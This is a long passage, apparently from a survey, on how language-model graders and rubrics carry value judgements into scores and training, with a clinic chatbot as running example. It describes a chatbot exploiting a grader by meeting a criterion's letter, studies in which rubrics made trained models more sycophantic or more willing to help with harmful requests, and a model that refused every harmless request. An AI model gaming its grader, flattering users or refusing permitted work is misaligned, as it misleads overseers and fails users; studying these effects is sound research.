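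The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. In the fitted weights, sycophancy counted against a response for GPT-OSS, made almost no difference for Qwen, and counted in a response's favour for Gemma. All three had the same written principles, so the principles alone didn't determine how each model treated sycophancy.

A fitted weight is indirect evidence, though. If sycophantic responses also tended to be warm or fluent in ways that the other 88 criteria missed, the weight on sycophancy would partly reflect those qualities. The weight also doesn't show whether Gemma would have favoured sycophancy even more without the constitution.

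Other studies have compared graders with and without a rubric, with mixed results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, found that a rubric barely changed self-preference. Graders moved their own answers up by 1.22 places in a ranking with a rubric and 1.26 without one. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) had models make yes-or-no judgements about values in 14 languages, first with only a definition and then with a rubric in which one criterion could decide the verdict. With the definition, Qwen-3.5-Plus was 42 percentage points more accurate on one class of items than on the other. The rubric reduced this imbalance to 10 points. With the same rubric, GPT-5.2 produced so many false positives that its imbalance reached 58 points. A rubric can therefore correct one grader's tendency and create a new one in another, so the clinic would have to check its own grader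 with its own rubric.

### When a model writes the rubric

A value judgement can also enter before grading starts, through the choice of criteria. Chen and colleagues report that language models now generate most rubrics. *ABench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle conflicts between values, uses rubrics made this way. For each question, the model Doubao-Seed-1.6 uses an expert's reference answer to set the number of criteria, their content and their weights. Criteria about "core value stances" usually get the highest weights and dominate the score. People spot-check the results.

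*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied how models design and apply their own scoring criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four kinds of text, typically five to eight for each. The models mostly named qualities that also appear in human rubrics, but emphasised different ones. For replies in a conversation, GPT-4o's criteria included depth, creativity, humour and politeness, whereas Llama's included fluency and understanding of the context. A witty reply would probably score higher under the first rubric than the second, whichever model did the grading.

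The researchers then had all the models apply the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. The table shows how closely the models' scores agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Text and author of the criteria | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, Llama's criteria | 0.73 (relevance) | 0.81 (fluency) |
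| Conversation, GPT-4o's criteria | 0.39 (creativity) | 0.78 (depth) |
| Biomedical summaries, Llama's criteria | −0.04 (relevance) | 0.16 (completeness) |
| Biomedical summaries, GPT-4o's criteria | −0.11 (use of terminology) | 0.18 (relevance) |

Individual models were much more consistent with themselves. Their scores mostly changed little when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" and interprets its own rubrics better than those written by people or other models.

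The biomedical results may have more to do with the difficulty of judging the summaries than with the rubrics. The models also did badly when they applied criteria that people had written for the same texts, with correlations to human scores between −0.09 and 0.30. The figures for conversation fit the idea of a dialect better, because agreement was lowest on creativity and humour, where a grader has to rely on taste. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may agree more.

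### Which criteria survive

Siro and colleagues checked how many of a model's criteria matched a human one, but a rubric can do well on that test and still omit something important. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured such omissions. It used legal and business tasks that involve reviewing documents for a company, such as a draft contract and supplier records, and writing a report. Experienced practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for each of four test tasks.

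OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol searched the documents in several ways and proposed between 336 and 478 criteria per task. Together, these covered 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria. But few people would want a rubric with 400 lines, so a second step has to choose among them. With no human rubric to consult, the system ranked each candidate $c$ by how closely it resembled others in the pool:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{N}(c)} \text{similarity}(c, c')$$

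where $\mathcal{N}(c)$ contains the five most similar candidates. A requirement that the model had proposed many times in different words scored high, and one that it had proposed only once scored low. For comparison, the researchers had a program choose from the same pool with the practitioners' rubric in view.

| Criteria kept | Human criteria covered, ranked by repetition | Human criteria covered, chosen with the human rubric |
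|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The top 60 criteria in the ranking, about as many as the human rubrics contained, left out more than half of what the practitioners wanted, although the model had already written it down. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a real system has to choose criteria without seeing the human rubric. The figures are provisional, because the model that generated the criteria also judged whether they matched the practitioners', and no person checked its judgements.

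The ranking formula measures how often a criterion is repeated, not how much it matters, so the rubric favours whatever the model tends to mention most. If the clinic generated a paracetamol rubric this way, the pool might contain a dozen versions of "states the dose clearly" and only one of "asks whether the patient has liver disease". The dozen would raise one another's ranking, and the single one might be dropped. Asking a language model to prune the list didn't help. In two versions of that approach, the combined measure of coverage and precision fell by 0.098, while the formula raised it by 0.066.

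Such omissions can change a grader's verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a test on 1,147 pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved graders' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length, and tended to neglect unstated requirements, including safety limits and whether a task was possible. The test's designers chose difficult pairs, so the improvement on ordinary ones is probably smaller.

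### From verdicts to a training signal

When a grader is used only to compare finished models, its mistakes distort the comparison but don't change the models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that in training, any systematic mistake becomes an incentive. Training favours whatever scores higher, so a model can take on the grader's values without being told what they are.

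A common training method, GRPO, shows how strong this effect can be. It converts the reward $r_i$ of each answer into an advantage by comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

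Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to the paracetamol question. All four state the dose, stay under 150 words and sound friendly, but two include the remark about drinking, which the grader treats as moralising.

| | Reward without the remark | Reward with the remark | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A (pharmacist) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +1 and −1 |
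| Weights B (clinic) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1 and −1 |

The pharmacist gave "does not moralise" half the weight that the clinic did, but training discourages the remark equally strongly under both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight whenever the answers differ on only one criterion. If the grader decides that the remark does not moralise, all four rewards are equal and the chatbot learns nothing from the group. If a grader returned only an overall score and rated the answers 0.71 and 0.70 because of a slight preference that no criterion mentions, the division would likewise cancel the small size of the gap. The weights matter again when the answers also differ in other ways, which they usually do. But as a chatbot masters the easy criteria, more of the remaining differences will concern the doubtful ones.

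*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* limits the problem by sending each criterion to the most reliable scorer available. If a language model can extract a value from the response, such as a time or an option letter, a program checks it. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A language model judges only the criteria that no program can check. For the clinic, a program would check the word limit, but the grader would still judge tone and moralising.

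A grader's verdicts can also enter training as preference labels, as in *Constitutional AI*. *When Rubrics Backfire* (ICLR 2026) found that ordinary-looking edits to a rubric can shift a grader's preferences without affecting its benchmark results, and that models trained on the grader's labels acquire the same shift.

The meaning of a criterion can even change during training while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift, and one of its causes is a model that learns to satisfy the letter of a criterion but not its spirit. They propose to measure drift by having the grader score a fixed set of responses at the start and again at step $t$:

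$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the two sets of scores for criterion $c_k$. Nobody has yet validated the measure. If the grader doesn't change and always gives the same response the same score, the drift is zero however much the chatbot exploits the grader. For example, the chatbot might learn to write "some people find it helps to drink less", which passes as a neutral fact, and this would not show up in the scores for the fixed responses. The measure suits systems in which the grader also learns during training.

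### Values measured after training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues traced values from a model-written rubric to a trained model. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a rubric for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured responses that "validate [the user's] views", and the social harmony rubric included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Most people would approve of both values by name, so a developer who read only the rubrics' titles would have no reason to expect a problem.

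For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that favoured it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, they tested the copies on about 3,300 messages designed to invite sycophancy. A separate grader, which had matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, judged whether each answer agreed with the user when it shouldn't have.

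| Training | Answers that agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|
| Rubrics favouring the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Rubrics favouring the opposite | 36.93% |

The copies trained for the value were more sycophantic than their counterparts in all 20 pairs. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points, and the largest, for supportiveness, was 5.98. The rubrics raised an already high rate of sycophancy by about two points compared with the neutral judge. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

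Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values because they were likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric's hidden preference can pass into a trained model, but not how often this happens by accident. It also used one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

Gaebler and colleagues changed only the weights on the criteria. For each prompt, they picked the candidate response with the highest reward and trained a model to imitate it. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models gave more conservative answers to questions about US politics, including on topics left out of training. Across the full range of weights, Gemma and Qwen spanned at least as wide a political range as the existing models the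 researchers used for comparison. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful and more willing to assist with harmful requests. A penalty on sycophancy made the models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. A rubric's premise about how to trade off criteria can thus become a general disposition of the trained model, and the rubric's owner can at least choose that premise deliberately.

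In their last experiment, the researchers found that a rubric limited the spread of a gender bias. Models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the trained models, which then also recommended films by gender. Reward models that could use only scores on the rubric's criteria passed on little of it. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently, but it didn't record which of them an answer favoured, so these reward models had almost no way to learn the stereotype from the altered labels.

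This protection depends on where the bias is. Gaebler and colleagues altered the preference labels, not the graders' scores on individual criteria. If a stereotype affected a grader's verdict on whether a recommendation was well reasoned, that verdict would still go into the reward. Similarly, a fixed list of criteria could keep a labeller's general dislike of health advice out of the clinic's reward, but it couldn't correct a grader that classed every mention of alcohol as moralising.

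## Testing graders for their own judgements and separating these from description

A grader that classes every mention of alcohol as moralising will pass that judgement on to the chatbot, and the score sheet won't show it. The clinic could look for such judgements by asking the grader in separate questions whether a reply has a feature and whether it breaks a rule, by reversing a criterion, or by comparing several graders.

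### Asking about the feature, then about the rule

The paired-question test adapts the experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues found that people reported features more readily than violations. The clinic chooses a rule that depends on a single feature, such as "an answer fails if it comments on the patient's drinking". It asks the grader in one call whether an answer comments on the patient's drinking, and in another call gives the grader the rule and asks whether the same answer breaks it. The calls need to be separate because a grader that sees both questions can make its responses match.

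Since the feature alone breaks the rule, the two rates should be equal. Suppose the clinic tests 200 answers and gets these results, which are invented:

| | Breaks the rule | Doesn't break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on drinking | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Doesn't comment on drinking | 4 | 116 | 120 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The grader finds the feature in 40% of answers and a violation in 32%. Its two judgements conflict on 24 answers, and these conflicts split 20 to 4. If both questions were equally prone to error, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests.

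The gap shows that asking for a verdict changes the grader's answers, but not why. The grader may approve of advice about alcohol, or it may require more certainty to report any violation. The clinic can check by repeating the test with a morally neutral rule, such as "an answer fails if it writes the dose in figures". If the gap is the same, the grader's view of advice about alcohol probably isn't the cause.

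A gap of zero doesn't show that the grader is free of judgement either. If the grader doesn't count sound medical advice as a "comment on drinking", it will answer "no" to both questions. The test therefore misses any judgement that has already affected what the grader counts as the feature.

For language models, this test is still a proposal. Jain and colleagues came close to it when they asked paired questions about crime and calling the police, but no rule connected the questions.

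### Reversing the criterion

The reversed-criterion test measures how often a grader follows a clear criterion that goes against its own preference. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that have the same length and style but differ on one feature, such as a warning about alcohol.
2. Ask the grader which answer is better without giving it a rubric. Repeat the question in both orders and keep the pairs on which its choice is stable.
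3. Give the grader the criterion "the better answer warns about alcohol" and record how often it chooses accordingly.
4. Repeat this with "the better answer leaves out any warning about alcohol".

For each pair, one criterion agrees with the grader's preference and the other opposes it. In an invented example, the grader follows the criterion 96% of the time when it agrees with the grader's preference and 81% when it doesn't. Occasional misreading of answers would lower both figures by about the same amount, so general error doesn't explain the 15-point gap.

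A simple model shows what the gap could mean. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the grader ignores the criterion and follows its preference, and let $e$ be its error rate in the rest. Its compliance is then

$$\text{agreeing} = q + (1-q)(1-e), \qquad \text{opposing} = (1-q)(1-e)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $q = 0.96 - 0.81 = 0.15$. The error rate is $e = 1 - 0.81/0.85 \approx 0.05$. On this model, the grader follows its preference in 15% of cases and makes ordinary mistakes in about 5% of the others. Accuracy across both conditions would be 88.5%, which looks respectable but hides the difference between them.

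The clinic would need a fair number of pairs, because the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points either way with 400 pairs in each condition, but about 12 with 50.

The wording could also produce a gap. If the grader prefers the warning in every pair, the opposing criterion always contains "leaves out", which may be harder to follow. The clinic could measure this effect by using the same two wordings for a feature the grader has no preference about. If the answers weren't matched closely enough, a gap that remains after this check may still come from a habit, such as favouring longer explanations. The test also can't show how the grader treats "appropriate tone", because nobody can measure compliance with a criterion whose meaning is open, though a vague criterion probably leaves more room for the grader's preference than a clear one.

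Researchers have published only part of this test so far. Bagaria and colleagues took two small models' responses to 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had another model reverse the criteria. The verdict should have changed every time, but their grader, Qwen2.5-7B, changed it in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for the other's.

These rates don't show a value preference, because the researchers didn't first record which responses the grader favoured without a rubric. A grader that simply returned "not met" most of the time could produce similar rates. If it did so 90% of the time regardless of the criterion, its verdict would change in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. At 80%, the figure would be 32%.

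A full test for a grader's own judgements would need criteria that reward opposite values. The rubrics in *Agent-ValueBench* would suit this test because they give points for callousness as well as for care.

### Comparing different graders

In a panel test, several graders apply the same criteria to the same answers, and the clinic looks for criteria they disagree on. Researchers have published many such comparisons, including the one in which five models disagreed about a right to equality.

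Some of the disagreement between graders comes from the scoring procedure. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three graders scored one small model's responses. When each grader received all the criteria at once and gave no reasons, GPT-5.1 found 55% of the criteria met and GPT-4o found 80%. When each criterion had a separate call and the grader gave a short explanation before the verdict, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. This halved the gap, and the remaining 12 points could reflect differences in ability or in values.

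Agreement among graders is good evidence that a verdict is correct when the criterion has a clear answer. The same researchers had people label 506 cases, half of them rewritten so that the correct verdict would change. When four graders from different developers agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the majority verdict when they split.

The criteria in that study came from tests of how well models follow instructions, which mostly involve little moral judgement. When graders agree on a criterion such as "does not moralise", their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If every developer has trained its models to be tactful about alcohol, the whole panel may fail a remark that the clinic's doctors would pass. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even very different kinds of graders often make the same mistakes. The clinic could reduce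 this risk by having its own staff judge some of the answers on which the graders agree.

A panel takes the least work of these tests because it needs no specially written pairs. The clinic could use it to find doubtful criteria, then study those with the other two tests. It could also study a few criteria on which all the graders agreed, in case they share a bias.

### Sorting the lines of a rubric

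Once the clinic knows that its grader's judgement affects the scores, it can try to move that judgement out of the grading. It first has to find the rubric lines that call for judgement. A line is descriptive if two people with opposite views of what makes a good answer could still agree on the verdict. If they couldn't, the line is mixed if it names something in the answer to look for, and wholly normative if it doesn't.

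| Line | Type | What the grader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | Descriptive | Nothing about quality |
| States the maximum daily dose | Descriptive | Nothing about quality |
| Does not moralise | Mixed | Which comments are reproaches |
| Appropriate tone | Mixed, with little description | Which tone suits which patient |
| As good as a doctor's answer | Normative | Almost everything |

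"Appropriate tone" is barely a mixed line, because the verdict depends on the word "appropriate". But "tone" identifies what the grader should examine, so the clinic has a starting point.

Descriptive rubric lines aren't always easy for a language model to grade. Pan, Lin and colleagues sorted 3,486 judgements into 13 types of criterion and measured how often graders matched the reference labels. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

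| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on number or length | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format and structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| General quality | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o did better on tone than on numerical limits, and o3-mini did the opposite, which is another reason to have a program check the word limit. The figures for tone are harder to interpret because language models produced the reference labels, and the researchers discarded cases on which the final two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, disagreed. The discarded cases probably included answers whose tone is open to dispute, so an accuracy of 79% on the rest doesn't show that a grader shares the clinic's idea of a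 good tone.

How the researchers selected cases also affects their other results. They began with criteria on which four graders disagreed when they received the whole list. If the four then agreed in separate calls, the case went into an "easy" set. If they still disagreed and the final two models settled it, it went into a "hard" set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7% on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%, but it was one of the four graders whose disagreements defined that set. GPT-4o, which was not one of the four, fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard one, so the hard cases do seem difficult.

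The same caution applies to the finding that separate calls are more accurate. Separate calls raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2%, but GPT-4.1 had helped label the easy cases using separate calls. Qwen2.5-32B, which did none of the labelling, improved less, from 69.9% to 77.4%. Two people who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so even a grader that judged exactly as they did would not score 100% on this benchmark.

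### Rewriting "appropriate tone"

The clinic rewrites a mixed line by separating the features the grader should look for from the clinic's opinion of them. For "appropriate tone", the features could be much the same as in the earlier checklist: whether the answer acknowledges the patient's complaint, contains a joke, describes the patient's character or gives a command about anything except the dose.

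The clinic then declares its standard. For routine questions about doses, an answer earns all three points for tone if it acknowledges the complaint and does none of the other things. It loses one point for omitting the acknowledgement and all three for any of the other faults. In an emergency, commands are welcome and the acknowledgement is optional. A nurse decides cases involving bereaved patients and any others the standard doesn't cover. The clinic explains that it chose this standard because patients who feel scolded stop asking questions.

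Suppose the paracetamol answer goes straight to the dose without mentioning the headache. It now earns two points for tone instead of three, so its score under the clinic's weights falls from 0.50 to 0.40. A doctor who thinks someone with a hangover just wants the dose can object to the line about acknowledgement. Under the old criterion, that doctor could only say the grader had misjudged the tone.

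The features still need some interpretation, because people can disagree about what counts as a joke. But the grader no longer has to decide whether jokes are acceptable.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built a training reward from this kind of split between description and judgement. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without lecturing people or refusing harmless ones. Human labellers had sometimes filled gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. For example, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

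The researchers replaced general instructions with 21 yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions. One was that the response "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request or their moral or ethical values". Others were that it contains a short apology or states that it can't comply. A grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The reward for completion $c$ of prompt $p$ was

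$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or of a combination of propositions, such as an "ideal" refusal, and $w_i$ is its weight.

Nobody had to decide directly how many points an apology was worth. OpenAI's policy ranked the kinds of response, and a program found weights that reproduced the ranking. For a better response $c_a$ and a worse one $c_b$, it minimised

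$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

If a polite refusal scores 2.0 and a judgemental one 1.5, the loss is 1 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The loss is zero when the polite refusal scores at least one point higher.

The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on 518 completions that the researchers had labelled by hand. Its accuracy was 91.2% for judgemental language and 99.6% for threats. It was least accurate, at 82.9%, on whether a response gave complete and accurate help, which requires more evaluative judgement than most of the other propositions.

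Mu and colleagues compared the trained model with one trained on human safety labels and one trained only for helpfulness. These are the results when people judged the responses:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

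Rule-based rewards score highest on F1, the harmonic mean of the other two figures. But F1 gives both kinds of failure the same weight, which is a judgement about how to trade one off against the other. Someone who considered unsafe content much worse than a needless refusal would choose the model trained on human labels.

In a first attempt, the model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation, although the labellers' instructions hadn't asked for this. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model hadn't learned to penalise refusals. Scoring the propositions directly during training avoids this loss of information.

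Most of the value judgement had moved into the policy. The researchers assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already deliberated about the policy, and left its design outside the scope of their work. For people at risk of self-harm, their simplified example policy requires encouragement to seek professional help, but it counts providing resources such as web links against a response. Many people would want such an answer to include a link to a crisis service. They can see this rule and dispute it, which they couldn't do if it were implicit in thousands of comparisons.

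The propositions made the reward for a refusal's style more explicit, but some judgement stayed outside the policy. The ordinary reward model still contributed its learned preferences, and the decision about which requests deserved a refusal depended partly on an automatic classifier. Human labellers agreed with the classifier on only 85% of the requests it marked as acceptable.

### A locked rubric with quoted evidence

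OpenAI's researchers wrote the propositions themselves. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn an existing rubric into a checklist. Their system, RULERS, then freezes the checklist so that the grader doesn't interpret the rubric again for every text.

The locked version contains 20 checklist items, grouped under qualities such as organisation, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The grader gives each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. If quality $k$ has a set of items $C_k$ with decisions $d_j$, its average is

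$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|}$$

Five items with decisions of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10 = 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The evidence a grader must give depends on the item. For a claim or a spelling mistake, it must quote the exact words, and a program checks that they appear in the text. For tone, the grader writes a short diagnosis of the whole text and supports it with quotations. If no quotation can justify a decision, the grader lowers its confidence or asks for human review.

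The last step is calibration against 200 texts that people have scored. A regression combines the grader's results into a single value $z$, which the system converts to the human scale:

$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)$$

$F_Z$ gives the position of $z$ among the grader's values, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same position. For example, an essay that ranks above 70% of the others by the grader's values receives the human score at the 70th percentile. The result is rounded to a whole score.

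Hong and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model:

| Task | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
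| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone closed between a third and just over half of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS. RULERS was clearly better than calibration alone for both kinds of essay, but the difference for summaries was within the margin of error. Across four models and four tasks, RULERS did best in 14 of 16 comparisons with uncalibrated methods.

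Removing the requirement for evidence lowered agreement on all four tasks by 0.02 to 0.05, though each drop is too small to be certain on its own. Quotations may be more useful for checking a verdict than for improving it. The program's check has limits, because a grader could accurately quote "it might be worth drinking less next time" to support either verdict on moralising.

Locking the rubric also doesn't remove the judgement needed to interpret it. The language model makes that judgement once, when it writes the checklist, and the system then applies it to every text. When the researchers had GPT-4o build the checklist for summaries three times, the number of items requiring a quotation varied widely. They acknowledge that the locked version may keep any vagueness in the original. One item in their example asks whether an essay's "overall readability is appropriate for the task". The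 grader marked this as partly met with lowered confidence, and the system did not recommend human review.

Calibration adds further unstated judgements. In the example, the regression uses essay length, which isn't one of the qualities the rubric describes. If the human markers tended to favour long essays, the system could learn to do the same. For the clinic, a person should therefore approve the checklist before the system locks it, and someone should check what the calibration rewards.

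### Does splitting lose something?

Balagopalan and colleagues describe normative judgement as a holistic process and warn that splitting it into facts and rules may create "a false promise of objectivity". A nurse may sense that an answer is cold even though it acknowledges the complaint and has none of the listed faults. That answer would get full marks on the checklist, and the item-by-item verdicts would make the score look more reliable than the nurse's impression.

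The essay results offer a partial test, because people had given each argumentative essay one overall score. If splitting the judgement into pieces lost much of what those markers saw, a checklist should have matched their scores less well than direct scoring did. With GPT-4o-mini, after calibration, the checklist method CheckEval reached 0.55 and direct scoring reached 0.54. RULERS did much better than both, but it also used human overall scores to decide how to combine the pieces. These results are evidence against a large general loss, although tone in a conversation with a patient may be harder to split than the quality of an essay.

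Mu and colleagues accept that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as overall coherence. This combination keeps the holistic judgement but leaves part of the reward unexplained.

Defenders of splitting can grant that a declared standard will miss some cold answers, but they reply that people can contest the standard. If the nurse finds ten cold answers that passed, the clinic can look for what they share and add a line to the standard. If a holistic grader passes the same ten, the clinic knows only that the grader disagrees with the nurse, and more instructions or a new model may or may not help.

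The reply to the objection about false objectivity works only if people can see the standard and have a way to change it. If the clinic publishes a score of 0.40 without the rules behind it, patients can't contest those rules. The clinic also needs to know how much the checklist misses. If nurses judged the overall tone of each of 100 new answers and disagreed with the checklist on 12, the staff could decide whether to add lines to the checklist, keep a separate human judgement of tone or accept the errors.

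Splitting a criterion into smaller checks carries little risk for a word limit or a dose. It also seems worth trying for tone, as long as the clinic keeps comparing the checklist results with the nurses' overall judgements. Otherwise, as patients ask new kinds of questions, the checklist will gradually stop matching the nurses' views without anyone noticing.

### Coverage, labour and deferred cases

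A grader that is not allowed to fill gaps in the rubric will leave some answers undecided. Stating more of the standard explicitly has limited benefit. In the chatbot comparisons studied by Pan, Xia and colleagues, adding a modest explicit premise settled another 2.5% of cases, and those verdicts contradicted human judgements more often than the earlier ones had. The undecided answers also tend to be the difficult ones, so a score based on the rest makes both the chatbot and the grader look better than they are.

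Specifying a standard takes work before any grading begins. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 completions and repeatedly revised the prompts for their propositions. RULERS needs human scores for calibration, and a new rubric or a different scoring scale may require new ones. It is also more expensive to run. GPT-4o-mini used about 4,800 tokens per argumentative essay with RULERS and 1,400 with direct scoring. Grading each criterion in a separate call adds to the expense.

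Some of this work saves effort later, when the standard changes. Mu and colleagues could correct a proposition's prompt and apply the correction to all their data at once, whereas a mistake in the instructions for human labellers might require collecting the labels again. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

Deferred cases are manageable when the clinic is checking finished answers. If it reviews 1,000 a day and the grader refers 5% of them to a nurse who needs two minutes for each, the nurse spends 100 minutes a day on them. But a training run that produces 100,000 answers would refer 5,000, which would take about 167 hours. The clinic could have the nurse judge a sample and extend those decisions to similar answers, but a grader would then have to decide which answers are similar. It could instead leave the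 doubtful criterion out of the reward for the deferred answers, or let the grader decide these cases and log them, so that the nurse can inspect the ones with the largest effect on training.
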